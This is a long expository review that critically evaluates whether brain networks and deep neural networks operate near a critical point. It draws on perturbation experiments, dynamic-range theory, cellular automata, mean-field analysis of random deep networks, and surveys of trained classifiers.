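For large populations, Carcamo and Lynn give the fitted bias as

h = artanh(M/M₀)/(n·M₀), where M₀ = √(M² + χ/n)

Suppose neurons are active in 5% of time bins, so M = −0.9, and χ = 10. The fitted h is −0.0032 for 1,000 neurons and −0.00045 for 10,000. The model moves seven times closer to the critical line although the measured statistics are the same. When Carcamo and Lynn shuffled each neuron's activity, the models were no longer critical, so the effect requires correlations. As with avalanches, though, we can't tell from the shuffle where the correlations come from.

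Activity in this model also jumps from one level to another when the model crosses its critical line, whereas the criticality hypothesis is about a transition where activity changes continuously. Near the line, the model switches between a mostly silent state and a mostly active one. In the 1,000-neuron example, it accounts for the correlations by having about 95% of the neurons active together in 0.3% of time bins. Carcamo and Lynn acknowledge that the model misses many features of neural activity, and say a brain can show signs of criticality without being critical.

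## Perturbation experiments: whether networks near criticality compute better

To find out what criticality does for a brain, if anything, researchers have to change a network's dynamics and measure whether it gets better or worse at something, since recordings of an undisturbed brain can't show this. Their results bear on three increasingly strong claims: that an avalanche statistic changes along with performance, that changing the dynamics changes performance, and that performance peaks because of the critical point itself. The criticality hypothesis is the third claim, but a drug that moves a network towards the critical point also alters its activity and its correlations, and either could cause the change in performance.

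### Why dynamic range should peak

Kinouchi and Copelli made the clearest theoretical argument in *Optimal Dynamical Range of Excitable Networks at Criticality* (2006). They simulated 100,000 units, each linked at random to about ten others. Outside stimuli reach each unit at rate r and make it fire if it is resting. A resting unit can also fire, with some probability, when a neighbour has just fired. After firing, a unit can't fire again for a few steps. The response F is the average fraction of units that are active.

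As the stimulus grows, F rises from its resting level to a maximum. Let r_0.1 and r_0.9 be the stimulus rates at which F has covered 10% and 90% of that range. The dynamic range, in decibels, is

Δ = 10·log₁₀(r_0.9/r_0.1)

so 10 decibels means a tenfold span of stimuli and 20 decibels a hundredfold span. For weak stimuli, the steady response roughly satisfies

r = (1 − m)·F + C·F²

where m is the branching parameter and C is a constant, about 4.45 in the example below. The squared term reflects activations that land on units that are already active or still recovering.

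When m is below 1 and the stimulus is weak, F is about r/(1 − m), so a stimulus 100 times weaker produces a response 100 times smaller. At m = 1 the first term vanishes and F is about √(r/C), so the same drop in the stimulus makes the response only ten times smaller. Above m = 1, the network stays active with no stimulus at all, and this background activity masks weak inputs. Solving Kinouchi and Copelli's full equation for ten neighbours and three recovery steps gives these values, with r in stimuli per unit per millisecond:

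| m | r_0.1 | r_0.9 | Dynamic range (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0220 | 1.03 | 16.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.0060 | 0.88 | 21.7 |
| 0.98 | 0.0024 | 0.85 | 25.6 |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.85 | 26.4 |
| 1.2 | 0.0062 | 0.96 | 21.9 |

Nearly all of the benefit is for weak stimuli, where coupling makes the network about eleven times more sensitive. The peak is also quite flat. The dynamic range of a network at m = 0.98 is less than 1 decibel below that of a critical one, so this argument explains why a brain might be near the critical point but provides little reason to expect it to be exactly there.

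*Predicting criticality and dynamic range in complex networks* (Larremore, Shew and Restrepo, 2010) points out that the peak is at m = 1 only if the units have similar numbers of links. Suppose half the units have 2 links and half have 18, and each link passes activity on with probability 0.08. The average unit then activates 0.8 others, which looks subcritical. But activity travels along links, and nine out of ten links lead to a well-connected unit, so a typical active unit activates more than 1.2 others and activity grows. The paper also found that homogeneous networks can reach a higher dynamic range than heterogeneous ones.

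### Drugs on slice cultures

Shew, Yang and colleagues (2009), in *Neuronal Avalanches Imply Maximum Dynamic Range in Cortical Networks at Criticality*, tested the prediction on 16 slice cultures of rat cortex. They used picrotoxin to weaken inhibition, and AP5, alone or with DNQX, to weaken excitation. In each condition they recorded an hour of spontaneous activity. They then shocked the culture through one electrode at strengths from 6 to 200 microamperes, 40 times at each strength, and added up the LFP dips in the half second after each shock.

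The experimenters introduced a statistic, κ, to measure distance from criticality. For each of ten avalanche sizes, they calculated the share of avalanches that should be smaller under a power law with exponent 3/2, then subtracted the share that was smaller in the recording. They averaged the ten differences and added 1. A κ of 1 means the recording matches the power law, a lower value means it has too many small avalanches, and a higher value means it has too many large ones.

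| Condition | κ | Dynamic range (dB) | Span of stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker excitation | 0.81 | 3.4 | 2.2-fold |
| No drug | 1.14 | 5.0 | 3.2-fold |
| Weaker inhibition | 1.51 | 2.4 | 1.7-fold |

With weaker excitation the cultures hardly responded to small shocks, and with weaker inhibition they responded almost fully to moderate ones. The theory predicts both failures. The spans were much smaller than in the model, which Shew and colleagues attribute to experimental noise. Shocks above 200 microamperes risked damaging the tissue, so the strongest ones used didn't always saturate the response.

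This is good evidence that changing a network's dynamics changes its performance, but weaker evidence about the critical point. κ measures how closely avalanches match a power law, and in simulations by Neto and colleagues, field potentials showed the same power law at m = 0.9 as at m = 0.999. The drug-free cultures were also in the state in which they had developed, and many kinds of interference might have reduced their performance. A stricter test would weaken excitation and inhibition together, so that κ returned to 1 with both drugs still present. If dynamic range also recovered, drug side effects would be a less likely explanation for the original decline.

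Another limitation of dynamic range is that it uses average responses. Shew and colleagues found that responses to the same shock varied most near κ = 1. A downstream neuron gets one response at a time, so greater variability could cancel some of the benefit.

Shew, Yang and colleagues (2010), in *Information capacity and transmission are maximized in balanced cortical networks*, took this variability into account. They recorded which of the 60 electrodes were active in each burst and calculated the entropy of these patterns, H = −Σ p_i·log₂ p_i, where p_i is the frequency of pattern i. Entropy is high when a network produces many different patterns about equally often. They also calculated how much information a response carried about the shock. This is the entropy of all responses minus the average entropy of responses to a single shock strength, so variability among responses to the same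 shock lowers this value. Both the entropy and the information about the shock peaked near κ = 1.

The estimate of transmitted information can be too high when patterns are diverse. With ten shock strengths and 40 responses to each, if all 400 responses were different, the estimate would be log₂ 400 − log₂ 40 = 3.3 bits, the maximum possible, even if the shocks had no influence on the patterns. The peak remained when Shew and colleagues merged the electrodes into a four-by-four grid, where patterns repeat more often, so this bias probably doesn't fully explain the peak.

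Shew and colleagues explain the entropy peak by two opposing effects. More excitation raises entropy at first because each site is active more often. If 16 sites are active independently, their entropy is 4.6 bits when each is active in 5% of bursts and 13 bits when each is active in 25%. But more excitation also makes the sites more correlated, which lowers entropy. If all 16 always acted together, the entropy could not exceed 1 bit. Shew and colleagues see criticality as the deeper explanation, since entropy also peaked near the critical point in their 16-site model. But the same two effects could produce a peak in any network where activity and correlation rise together, including one with no critical point.

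In *Maximizing Sensory Dynamic Range by Tuning the Cortical State to Criticality*, Gautam, Hoang and colleagues (2015) repeated the test in anaesthetised rats, recording spikes instead of field potentials and stimulating the whiskers instead of shocking the tissue. Cortical activity ranged from weakly correlated with small fluctuations to strongly correlated with large ones. It often shifted between these states on its own, and the researchers also shifted it by manipulating inhibition. Dynamic range was highest in one state, which they identified as criticality. This makes it less likely that the result in cultures came from overlapping electrodes or the artificial stimulus.

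### Closing one eye

Ma and colleagues (2019) asked whether a brain returns to criticality after a disturbance. They followed spikes in the visual cortex of freely moving rats for nine days. The network stayed near criticality in both light and dark until the researchers closed one eye, which disrupted criticality at once. Recovery took 48 hours according to the paper's abstract, although a news release from Washington University in St. Louis, *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing*, gives 24. The firing rates of individual neurons did not fall until more than a day after the disruption began, so the change in the avalanches did not simply result from fewer spikes.

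Hengen, who led the study, says in the release that the exponent relation is the only true signature of criticality so far and the basis of all their measurements. Destexhe and Touboul later showed that independent neurons with a shared rate can satisfy the same relation. The departure and return still show that something in the network changed and recovered, but the relation can't establish that the network returned to a critical point.

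Wu, Hengen and colleagues found in *Homeostatic mechanisms regulate distinct aspects of cortical circuit dynamics* that correlations between pairs of neurons also dropped and then recovered during prolonged visual deprivation. In their model, neurons restored correlations by rescaling the strength of their synapses, and restored firing rates by adjusting their own excitability. Because avalanche statistics depend heavily on correlations, a brain that regulated only correlations might seem to regulate criticality. The slow resources that Sipling and colleagues proposed would also need time to recover.

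The eye-closure results concern regulation more than computation. The eye was still closed when the statistics recovered, and a normal exponent relation doesn't measure how well the rat could see. To link the avalanche statistics to computation, an experimenter would have to test the rat's vision repeatedly and check whether it changed with those statistics more closely than it changed with correlations or firing rates.

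### Criticality as a set point

In *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?*, Hengen and Shew propose that criticality is a homeostatic set point, a target to which the brain returns. They argue that development, plasticity and homeostasis all converge on it because it is the best state for computation in general.

Some of the best evidence that criticality is a set point for the brain comes from sleep. *Sleep restores an optimal computational regime* describes continuous recordings from rats over 10 to 14 days. Networks moved away from criticality while the animals were awake and returned to it during sleep, and the size of the shift depended on what the animals had experienced. This suggests a purpose for sleep that slow brain waves, the usual marker of sleep pressure, do not explain. But waking also changes synapses and uses up chemical resources, so sleep might restore one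 of those instead, and the avalanche statistics might change as a result.

The evidence from disease is more mixed. *Why Brain Criticality Is Clinically Relevant*, a 2020 review, covers work on epilepsy, neurodegeneration, anaesthesia and several other areas. Epilepsy is the most natural fit because a seizure looks like supercritical activity. For stroke, *Investigating structural and functional aspects of the brain's criticality in stroke* describes an earlier computational model, built from patients' brain connections, in which losing criticality was related to the severity of the stroke and regaining it was related to recovery. But a brain might remain critical even after a serious injury, according to the same paper. A disease can also shift an avalanche statistic without the shift causing any symptoms. Showing that the shift causes symptoms would require a treatment that restored the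 dynamics and relieved the symptoms while leaving the original damage in place.

Recent recordings from awake mice are also difficult to reconcile with a single set point. Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues (2026), in *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality*, imaged thousands of neurons in the visual cortex and separated their activity into overlapping avalanches. They found several subnetworks at different distances from the critical point. Those linked to arousal were the closest and had the best dynamic range. If different subnetworks have different targets, one value for the whole cortex mixes them together. The study did not move any subnetwork towards or away from criticality, so the link it found between closeness to criticality and dynamic range is a correlation.

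Sipling and colleagues' objection about energy, that a brain may need only adequate performance, becomes stronger when we count the extra spikes. As m rises from 0.98 to 0.999, the mean avalanche grows from 50 activations to 1,000, so the same weak input would produce about twenty times as many spikes. In Kinouchi and Copelli's model, this change in m adds less than 1 decibel of dynamic range. A brain could save energy by reducing its input or its connections, but it would need some benefit other than dynamic range to justify moving m so close to 1.

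Long memory is one possible benefit of operating near the critical point, though it may not always be useful. *Dynamic Adaptive Computation* (2018) proposes that cortical networks stay below the critical point and adjust their distance from it, because the best distance depends on the task. Near that point, small adjustments have large effects. Moving from m = 0.98 to m = 0.99, for example, doubles the memory time without any phase transition.

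### The same network on easy and hard tasks

Cramer, Stöckel and colleagues (2019), in *Control of criticality and computation in spiking neuromorphic networks with plasticity*, tested whether networks near criticality compute better, using a chip with 32 electronic neurons that communicate by spikes. Each neuron has 32 synapses. The researchers chose how many carried outside input, and the rest connected the neurons to one another. A learning rule kept firing rates stable, so when there was little outside input, the neurons developed strong connections among themselves and the network moved close to criticality.

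Cramer and colleagues tested whether their network was near criticality in more ways than most brain studies can. Near criticality, avalanche sizes followed a power law over two orders of magnitude with an exponent close to 1.5, and the branching parameter m approached 1. The memory time they measured directly agreed with the one they calculated from m. Software versions of the network with more neurons had larger avalanches, as a critical network should.

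They then sent the network a stream of random bits and trained a linear readout on 16 of the neurons to output either the sum or the parity of the last n bits. If the last five bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the sum is 3 and the parity is odd. Parity is harder because changing any one bit reverses the answer, so no weighted sum of the bits can compute it. Increasing n makes both tasks harder because the network has to retain more bits.

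The network did best on the 5-bit sum when it was away from criticality, and on the 25-bit sum when it was close to it. The researchers also switched one network between strong input, which kept it away from criticality, and weak input, which kept it close. It did better on the 5-bit parity task with strong input and on the 15-bit task with weak input. Memory explains the difference, because traces of the input lasted about 60 milliseconds near criticality instead of 20. A task that depends on old bits needs those traces, but they interfere when a task depends only on recent bits.

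Cramer and colleagues also measured how much information the whole network stored and how much passed between its neurons, independent of any task. These quantities rose as the networks approached criticality, even in networks that were getting worse at the easy tasks. This limits what we can conclude from the cortex experiments, because entropy and transmitted information measure how much could be read out of a network, not whether it solves a particular problem. Cramer and colleagues remark that maximal capacity is "typically not necessary".

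Unlike a correlation across brains, this experiment changed the dynamics and measured performance on a known task. But it doesn't isolate the critical point as the cause, because replacing outside connections with internal ones also changes how strongly each neuron represents the input. Changing the input rate instead gave the same pattern, which strengthens the evidence, but this also affects memory and input strength together. The memory times alone seem to explain the results, so a network with equally long memory from another source, such as slow synapses, might do just as well on the hard tasks. Researchers have closer control over deep networks, where they can impose criticality during training and compare the outcome.

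### Evolving rules at the edge of chaos

A dispute over cellular automata had raised the same problem decades earlier. The automata in question were rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that all updated together. A rule table specified a cell's next value for every combination of its current value and those of its three neighbours on either side, so the table had 2^7 = 128 entries. Langton's parameter, usually written λ but unrelated to the Lyapunov exponent, is the fraction of entries that give a 1. When it is close to 0, most rows soon become all zeros. As it rises towards one half, a randomly chosen rule becomes more likely to behave chaotically.

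In *Adaptation toward the edge of chaos* (1988), Norman Packard evolved cellular automaton rules to solve a majority task. A successful rule turns every cell to 1 if the starting row has more 1s than 0s, and every cell to 0 if it has fewer. Packard repeatedly kept the best rules, recombined them and introduced random changes. He reported that the rules gathered near 0.23 and 0.83, the approximate values of Langton's parameter where he located the transition to chaos. Many readers took this as evidence that evolution favours the edge of chaos because computation works best there.

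Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, ran the evolution again and could not reproduce the result. In their evolved rules, the fraction of entries giving 1 was much closer to one half. They also explained why the majority task favours a fraction near one half, whatever happens at the transition to chaos. The task treats 0s and 1s alike, so exchanging them throughout should leave a rule's performance unchanged. A rule that gives 1 in only 23% of its entries tends to remove 1s, so it will misjudge many rows in which 1s have a narrow majority.

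Their result undermines the use of Langton's parameter as a measure of computational ability. It doesn't refute every link between computation and phase transitions, since it concerns one task and one parameter. Two simpler rules, in which each cell's next value depends only on itself and its two immediate neighbours, illustrate the problem with the parameter. In one, every cell keeps its current value. In the other, a cell becomes 1 when exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Both rule tables give a 1 in four of their eight entries, so the parameter is one half for each. Yet the first rule leaves every row unchanged, while the second spreads a change in a single cell ever further along the row.

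## Theory and simulation of untrained deep networks

Packard and his critics had to locate the transition to chaos by simulation. In a deep network with random weights, researchers can locate it with a short calculation, so they can compare avalanche statistics with an independently known critical point. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues introduced the calculation for deep networks in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016). Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues then used it in *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) to predict which networks could learn.

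### How signals pass through random layers

Take a network with N units per layer, weights of variance σ_w²/N and biases of variance σ_b². In a wide layer, the weighted sums that enter the activation function φ follow a bell curve centred on zero, and their variance q describes the whole layer. From one layer to the next it changes as

q_(l+1) = σ_w²·E[φ(√q_l·x)²] + σ_b²

where x is a standard normal variable and E is the average over it. Physicists call this a mean-field calculation. It replaces a sum over the units by its expected value, which is exact only for infinitely wide layers.

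For tanh and small signals, the average is about q − 2q², because tanh flattens large values. Without biases, the signal dies out when σ_w² is below 1. Just above 1, it settles at

q* ≈ ½·(1 − 1/σ_w²)

The active fraction in Muñoz's spreading model was 1 − 1/r, so the signal variance rises from zero in the same way. At exactly σ_w² = 1, the variance falls slowly with depth l, as 1/(2l), and is still about 0.0017 after 300 layers. At σ_w² = 0.9, it would be below 10⁻¹³ at the same depth.

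The correlation c between two inputs has its own update. Once q has settled at q*,

c_(l+1) = (σ_w²·E[φ(u)·φ(v)] + σ_b²)/q*

where u and v are normal variables with variance q* and correlation c_l. Two identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 is always a solution. To find out whether similar inputs converge, follow a small gap between them. Each unit multiplies the gap by the slope φ′, so the squared gap changes per layer by an average factor of

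χ₁ = σ_w²·E[φ′(√q*·x)²]

The quantity 1 − c is proportional to the squared gap. When χ₁ is below 1, it shrinks as χ₁^l, or e^(−l/ξ_c), where ξ_c = −1/ln χ₁ is the correlation depth. The correlation depth has the same formula as the memory time of a branching process, with χ₁ in place of m, and becomes infinite at χ₁ = 1. When χ₁ is above 1, similar inputs separate until their correlation reaches a value that doesn't depend on their initial correlation.

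The Lyapunov exponent is half of ln χ₁, so it is zero at χ₁ = 1, the edge of chaos. This condition defines a curve in the plane of weight variance σ_w² and bias variance σ_b². For tanh networks, the curve starts at σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0, and both variances increase along it, with σ_w² reaching 1.76 at σ_b² = 0.05.

Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers at σ_b² = 0.05 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Networks could learn if they were no deeper than about six correlation depths, which is 57 layers at χ₁ = 0.9 and about 600 at χ₁ = 0.99. The squared size of the gradient is multiplied by the same factor χ₁ at each layer on the way back through the network. Over 300 layers, it shrinks to 0.2% of its starting value at χ₁ = 0.98 and grows 380-fold at χ₁ = 1.02. This is strong evidence that the calculation matters for learning, because the depth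 limit depended only on the two variances and held across datasets, training times and optimisers. But Schoenholz and colleagues could not explain why the limit was about six correlation depths.

An infinite correlation depth doesn't mean that correlations survive. It means only that they decay more slowly than an exponential. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, gives the decay on the line as

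ε_l = ε_0/(1 + κ·ε_0·l)

where ε = 1 − c and κ grows with the signal variance, and so with the biases. Suppose κ = 0.05 and two pairs of inputs start with ε of 1 and 0.1. After 300 layers they have 0.063 and 0.04, so a tenfold difference has become a 1.6-fold one. At κ = 0.001 it would still be nearly eightfold. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, conclude that the output correlation can usefully depend on the input at unlimited depth only at the end of the line, where σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0.

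Two transitions meet at that point. One is in signal strength, from silence to lasting activity, and exists only without biases. The other is the edge of chaos, which *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2023) also treats as an absorbing transition. Its absorbing state is one in which the two inputs have become identical.

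### Avalanches across layers

Ghavasieh and colleagues first published their avalanche analysis in September 2025 and revised it in October 2026. They define signal strength as √q, measured in a network of finite width. An avalanche is a run of layers in which the signal is stronger than the input. If the input has strength 0.10 and the next layers have 0.12, 0.15, 0.11 and 0.09, the avalanche lasts three layers. Its size is the total excess over the input, 0.08, which they multiply by √N.

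Researchers simulated tanh networks with 3,000 layers, no biases and seven widths from 25 to 1,000 units. They used random inputs with strength 0.1, drew new weights after every 5,000 inputs and stopped at about four million avalanches. Avalanche sizes followed a power law over more than three orders of magnitude, and durations did so over more than two.

| | τ_s | τ_d | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh networks (Ghavasieh and colleagues) | 1.34 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
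| Random-walk excursions | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Critical branching process | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

For the tanh networks, τ_s and τ_d are extrapolated to infinite width. At width 1,000, the exponent relation predicted a γ of 1.588, compared with 1.53 from the fit and 1.58 ± 0.11 from the shape collapse. Ghavasieh and colleagues place the networks in the same class as Barkhausen noise, the crackling of a magnet whose regions flip in sudden jumps. Experiments on such magnets give a τ_s of 1.33 ± 0.05 and a τ_d of 1.5 ± 0.07.

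The power laws were not an independent prediction, because Ghavasieh and colleagues chose the weight variance for each width by scanning for the straightest distributions. The best values were slightly above 1, by about 0.03 at width 25 and 0.001 at width 1,000. Caesar's analysis offers a reason for this. In a narrow layer of width N, the signal variance is multiplied by σ_w² times the average of N squared random numbers. This average fluctuates around 1, which makes a typical product shrink. For example, multiplying by 1.1 and then by 0.9 gives 0.99. To compensate, σ_w² must be about 1 + 1/N, which is 1.04 at width 25 and 1.001 at width 1,000. The scan therefore found roughly the variance at which a typical signal neither grows nor shrinks.

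Sending the same input through the same network twice gives the same avalanche. Unlike the distribution of bursts in a brain, the distribution of these avalanches therefore describes variation across random networks and inputs rather than fluctuations over time.

### What the exponents add

Ghavasieh (2025), in *Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, explains where the exponents come from. He adds the fluctuations of a finite layer to the mean-field update:

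dq/dl = h + r·q − a·q² + √(2D₁·q + 2D₂·q²)·ξ

Here h is the constant drive from biases, r is the distance from the critical weight variance, a is the flattening effect of the activation function, and ξ is random noise. For tanh, D₁ is zero and D₂ is about 1/N, so the noise is proportional to the signal. The logarithm of q then changes by a random amount at each layer, with a standard deviation of √(2/N). When the average step is zero, ln q is a random walk and the avalanches are its excursions above the starting value. The fair coin in the null models had the same exponents because it also produces a random walk.

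A researcher could check for this balance directly by averaging the change in ln q per layer. A researcher who already knows that the average is zero learns from the exponents only that the steps have a finite spread and are nearly independent over long stretches, and nothing about what the network computes. A purely linear network, with φ(x) = x, has the same noise term and so should have the same exponents, even though a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can.

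For these networks, supporters of the critical interpretation can rightly reply that this balance is itself the critical condition. In the mean-field equations, the steady signal rises continuously from zero at σ_w² = 1, where its sensitivity to σ_w² becomes infinite. Each layer's activity also determines the next, whereas the neurons in Beggs's coin tosses had no influence on each other. But all of this follows from the update equation, and the avalanches only confirm the critical point already derived from it. They would not be enough to identify one in a trained network or a brain, where nobody has such an equation.

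The exponents also don't show which quantity is critical. Caesar tracked the gap between two similar inputs instead of the signal strength of a single input. Along the edge of chaos, after correcting for finite width, the logarithm of this gap is also a random walk without drift. Its avalanches have the same exponents of 4/3 and 3/2, including where biases have removed the transition in signal strength.

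Ghavasieh's theory also predicts that a different activation function could switch a network to the exponents of a branching process if the D₁ term dominates, so that the noise grows as √q. He confirmed this in simulations, but no real network could use the activation function he chose, because its square, which he specified as 10⁻²⁰ + 0.001x + x² − x⁴/2, would be negative for x between about −0.001 and 0. For a real activation function, D₁ is above zero only if φ(0) is not zero, and a nonzero φ(0) also acts as a constant drive. At a width of 1,000, this drive would be about 500 times as large as D₁, so the signal would never die out. The random-walk result for tanh does not depend on this part of the theory.

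### Biases, strong inputs and quasi-criticality

Biases remove the transition in signal strength because they keep every layer active even when the input has faded. In the mean-field equation for small signals, with r = σ_w² − 1, the steady variance becomes

q* ≈ (r + √(r² + 8σ_b²))/4

With biases, q* is above zero for every r, so there is no longer a silent phase. The σ_w-susceptibility, which is the change in √q* per unit change in σ_w², is infinite at r = 0 without biases but has a finite peak with them. Differentiating the formula puts the peak at r = √(8σ_b²/3), where its height is about 0.22/√r.

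| Bias variance σ_b² | Susceptibility peaks at σ_w² of | Height of the peak | Edge of chaos at σ_w² of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.002 | 5.4 | 1.02 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.005 | 3.0 | 1.04 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.016 | 1.7 | 1.09 |

Ghavasieh and colleagues call the line of peaks "Widom-like", after a line of maximal response in fluids. Their line meets the edge of chaos only at the critical point, and away from that point the network is only quasi-critical. On the edge of chaos, the correlation depth is infinite for any bias variance, so a network with biases can be critical for the gap between inputs without being critical for signal strength.

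Strong inputs affect the avalanches in a similar way. As the input strength rose from 0.1 to 1 and then 1.7, the weight variance that gave the best power laws rose from 1.005 to 1.025 and then 1.05, and the susceptibility peak shrank. Researchers usually rescale their data to a strength of about 1, so Ghavasieh and colleagues argue that networks in practical use can't be exactly critical. This argument is stronger for biases than for inputs, because a bias acts in every layer, while the input acts only at the first and doesn't affect the steady state of an infinitely deep network. Strong input therefore doesn't remove the transition from the equations, though it can hide the transition in a network of limited depth.

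Dropout, which silences random units during training, removes the edge of chaos. If the network silences different units for two copies of the same input, their activations differ, so a correlation of c = 1 is no longer a solution. Schoenholz and colleagues found that silencing 1% of units limited trainable networks to about 100 layers.

### Which initialisations learn

To connect susceptibility with learning, Ghavasieh and colleagues trained tanh networks with 300 layers of 300 units, starting from many combinations of σ_w² and σ_b². They trained on 25,600 MNIST images for ten passes and on 38,400 CIFAR-10 images for up to 100. They measured accuracy on the training images, so the experiment tests whether a network can learn at all, not how well it generalises.

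As the bias variance increased, the range of weight variances at which networks could learn narrowed and moved to higher values. The position of the susceptibility peak tracked the lower end of this range, with a correlation of 98% for MNIST and 99% for CIFAR-10. At a bias variance of about 0.006, no MNIST network learned. Networks on most of the edge of chaos therefore trained poorly, although the correlation depth is infinite everywhere on it. Ghavasieh and colleagues conclude that high susceptibility predicts learning better than closeness to a critical point.

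Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because both quantities rise with the bias variance. The positions of the edge of chaos in the table above also have a correlation of more than 99% with the positions of the peaks, so we can't use such a figure to choose between the two lines. The height of the peak is a better test, since it falls as the trainable range narrows. The logarithm of the height had a correlation of 83% with the width of the range on MNIST and 58% on CIFAR-10.

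The networks Ghavasieh and colleagues studied may also have trained poorly partly because training was short. Schoenholz and colleagues found trainable networks near the edge of chaos at a bias variance of 0.05, eight times the value at which Ghavasieh and colleagues found none. Schoenholz and colleagues searched for a learning rate and trained for up to 14,000 steps on MNIST, whereas Ghavasieh and colleagues used a fixed rate and 2,000 steps.

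Biases may also hurt because they erase information about how similar inputs are. Larger biases raise κ, so pairs of inputs that start with very different similarities end up with nearly the same similarity. Caesar measured how much of this information survived and found that it began to fall once κ times the depth reached about 2. This predicts, without reference to susceptibility, that a deep network should do worse further along the edge of chaos.

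Caesar's training runs also separate the two kinds of criticality. He trained networks on MNIST with 96 layers of 64 units and no biases. At this width, a typical signal keeps its strength at σ_w² = 1.016, while the gap between two inputs keeps its size at 1.31. Average test accuracy was 74% at the first value and 90% at the second, and 18 of 100 networks reached 85% training accuracy at the first value, compared with 91 of 100 at the second. The second group also had a rescaled first layer, but in a separate experiment on pictures of clothing, rescaling added at most two percentage points. In these narrow networks, the first value, where signal avalanches should be scale-free, was clearly not the best for learning. This result is compatible with the other experiment if the susceptibility peak marks where learning becomes possible rather than where it works best.

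Ghavasieh and colleagues limit their avalanche results to networks at initialisation. Their calculation assumes independent random weights, but training makes the weights depend on the data and on each other, so the calculation gives no reason to expect a trained network to remain critical.

### Residual networks

The same group looked for avalanches in three residual networks (ResNets), image classifiers in which each block adds its output to its input through a skip connection. ResNets also use batch normalisation, which standardises the values in each channel and then multiplies them by an adjustable scale. The normalisation changes the signal strength so much from layer to layer that the strength of the input no longer works as a threshold, so the researchers gave each layer its own threshold, at zero to three standard deviations above its average strength. They counted every operation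 as a layer, which gave the networks 60, 158 and 464 layers. They then sent a million inputs through each network, again without training.

Avalanche sizes and durations roughly followed power laws, and γ was close to 2 at every threshold, as in a branching process. But the power laws and the relation between size and duration were weaker than in the tanh networks, and some of the largest avalanches grew far beyond the trend. Ghavasieh and colleagues could not tell whether the method or the architecture was responsible. They suggest that training might prevent these outliers because it adjusts batch normalisation to the data.

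A γ of 2 is weak evidence for a critical point here. The smallest network has at most 60 layers, so its durations can't span two orders of magnitude. An excess that grew in proportion to depth would also give a γ of 2, because its sum over d layers is proportional to d². Skip connections might cause such growth, as they carry an unusually strong signal forward while each block adds to it. Ghavasieh's theory doesn't explain the value either. ResNets use the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its output is zero when its input is zero, so on its own it should lead to random-walk exponents.

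A second test varied the scale in batch normalisation and measured signal strength relative to its typical fluctuations. The response peaked at a scale of about 1. Davis and Frank had reported in 2022 that networks performed well at scales between 0.1 and 1, and worse above 1 and below about 0.05. The peak is therefore at the upper end of the good range, and networks also learned well at a tenth of that scale.

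### Changing the activation function

Without biases, the transition occurs at a weight variance of 1/φ′(0)², where φ′(0) is the activation function's slope at zero. This critical variance is 1 for tanh and 4 for Swish, a smooth function whose slope at zero is one half. The activation function's curvature determines how signals change with depth at this variance. Signals slowly fade with tanh, because it flattens them, but grow with Swish.

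Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, used this opposition to create a new transition. They assigned Swish to each unit with probability p and tanh otherwise, and adjusted the weight variance so that very weak signals kept their strength. To the next order, tanh contributes −2q² to the update and Swish contributes +(3/16)q². The two cancel when

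(3/16)·p = 2·(1 − p)

which gives p = 32/35, or about 0.91. Nearly eleven Swish units are needed to offset one tanh unit. At this mixture, weak signals neither fade nor grow with depth to this order, as in a ReLU network, although every unit is smooth.

In simulated networks of 20 layers with 500 units each, the transition was at about 0.83 when the inputs had a variance of 1. Three measures gave the same position: the signal variance stayed level across the layers, small changes to the input kept their size, and the Lyapunov exponent crossed zero. An input variance of 1 is too large for the small-signal calculation to be accurate. When Lesser and Chowdhury reduced it to 0.05, the transition moved to 0.89. The critical mixture therefore depends on the variance of the inputs as well as on the activation functions.

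Lesser and Chowdhury also trained networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate mixture on both datasets. The best mixture was close to 0.83 on MNIST and further from it on Fashion-MNIST. But these networks had only two hidden layers, and according to the paper's analysis, a shallow network is nearly critical at any mixture because small changes per layer have too few layers to accumulate over. The benefit may therefore come from having two kinds of unit rather than from criticality. Training mixtures with no transition, such as ReLU with tanh, would help separate these explanations, as would checking whether the best mixture moves closer to the predicted one in deeper networks.

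## Surveys of trained networks: criticality measures against accuracy

The mean-field calculation doesn't cover trained networks, so researchers have to measure whether a trained network is near a critical point. Several groups have done this, and some have compared the results with accuracy. Because they mostly measured existing networks without altering them, a correlation between criticality and accuracy may come from something else that accurate networks have in common.

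### Eighty image classifiers

Vock and Meisel took 80 classifiers from Torchvision, a public library of image models. All were trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They came from 21 architecture families, including residual networks and vision transformers.

Vock and Meisel use two measures of criticality in the survey. The first, σ, is the average absolute activation in the output layer divided by that in the input layer. They treat σ = 1 as critical and use Σ = |1 − σ| as the distance from it. This σ is a simpler ratio than the one in their 2026 paper. The second measure is the Lyapunov exponent, λ = ln(Λ)/L, where Λ is the network's largest gain for a small change in its input and L is the number of modules from which the code assembles the network.

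Newer networks were more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between year and accuracy. They also tended to have a smaller Σ and a smaller λ (rank correlations with year of −0.37 and −0.46), and both measures fell more than tenfold over the decade. Every network had a positive λ, so Vock and Meisel classified them all as supercritical, but the more accurate networks had a λ closer to zero.

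The criticality hypothesis predicts that accuracy peaks at λ = 0 and falls on both sides. No network in the survey was subcritical, so the data can't show a peak. They are equally consistent with the simpler rule that lower gain is better.

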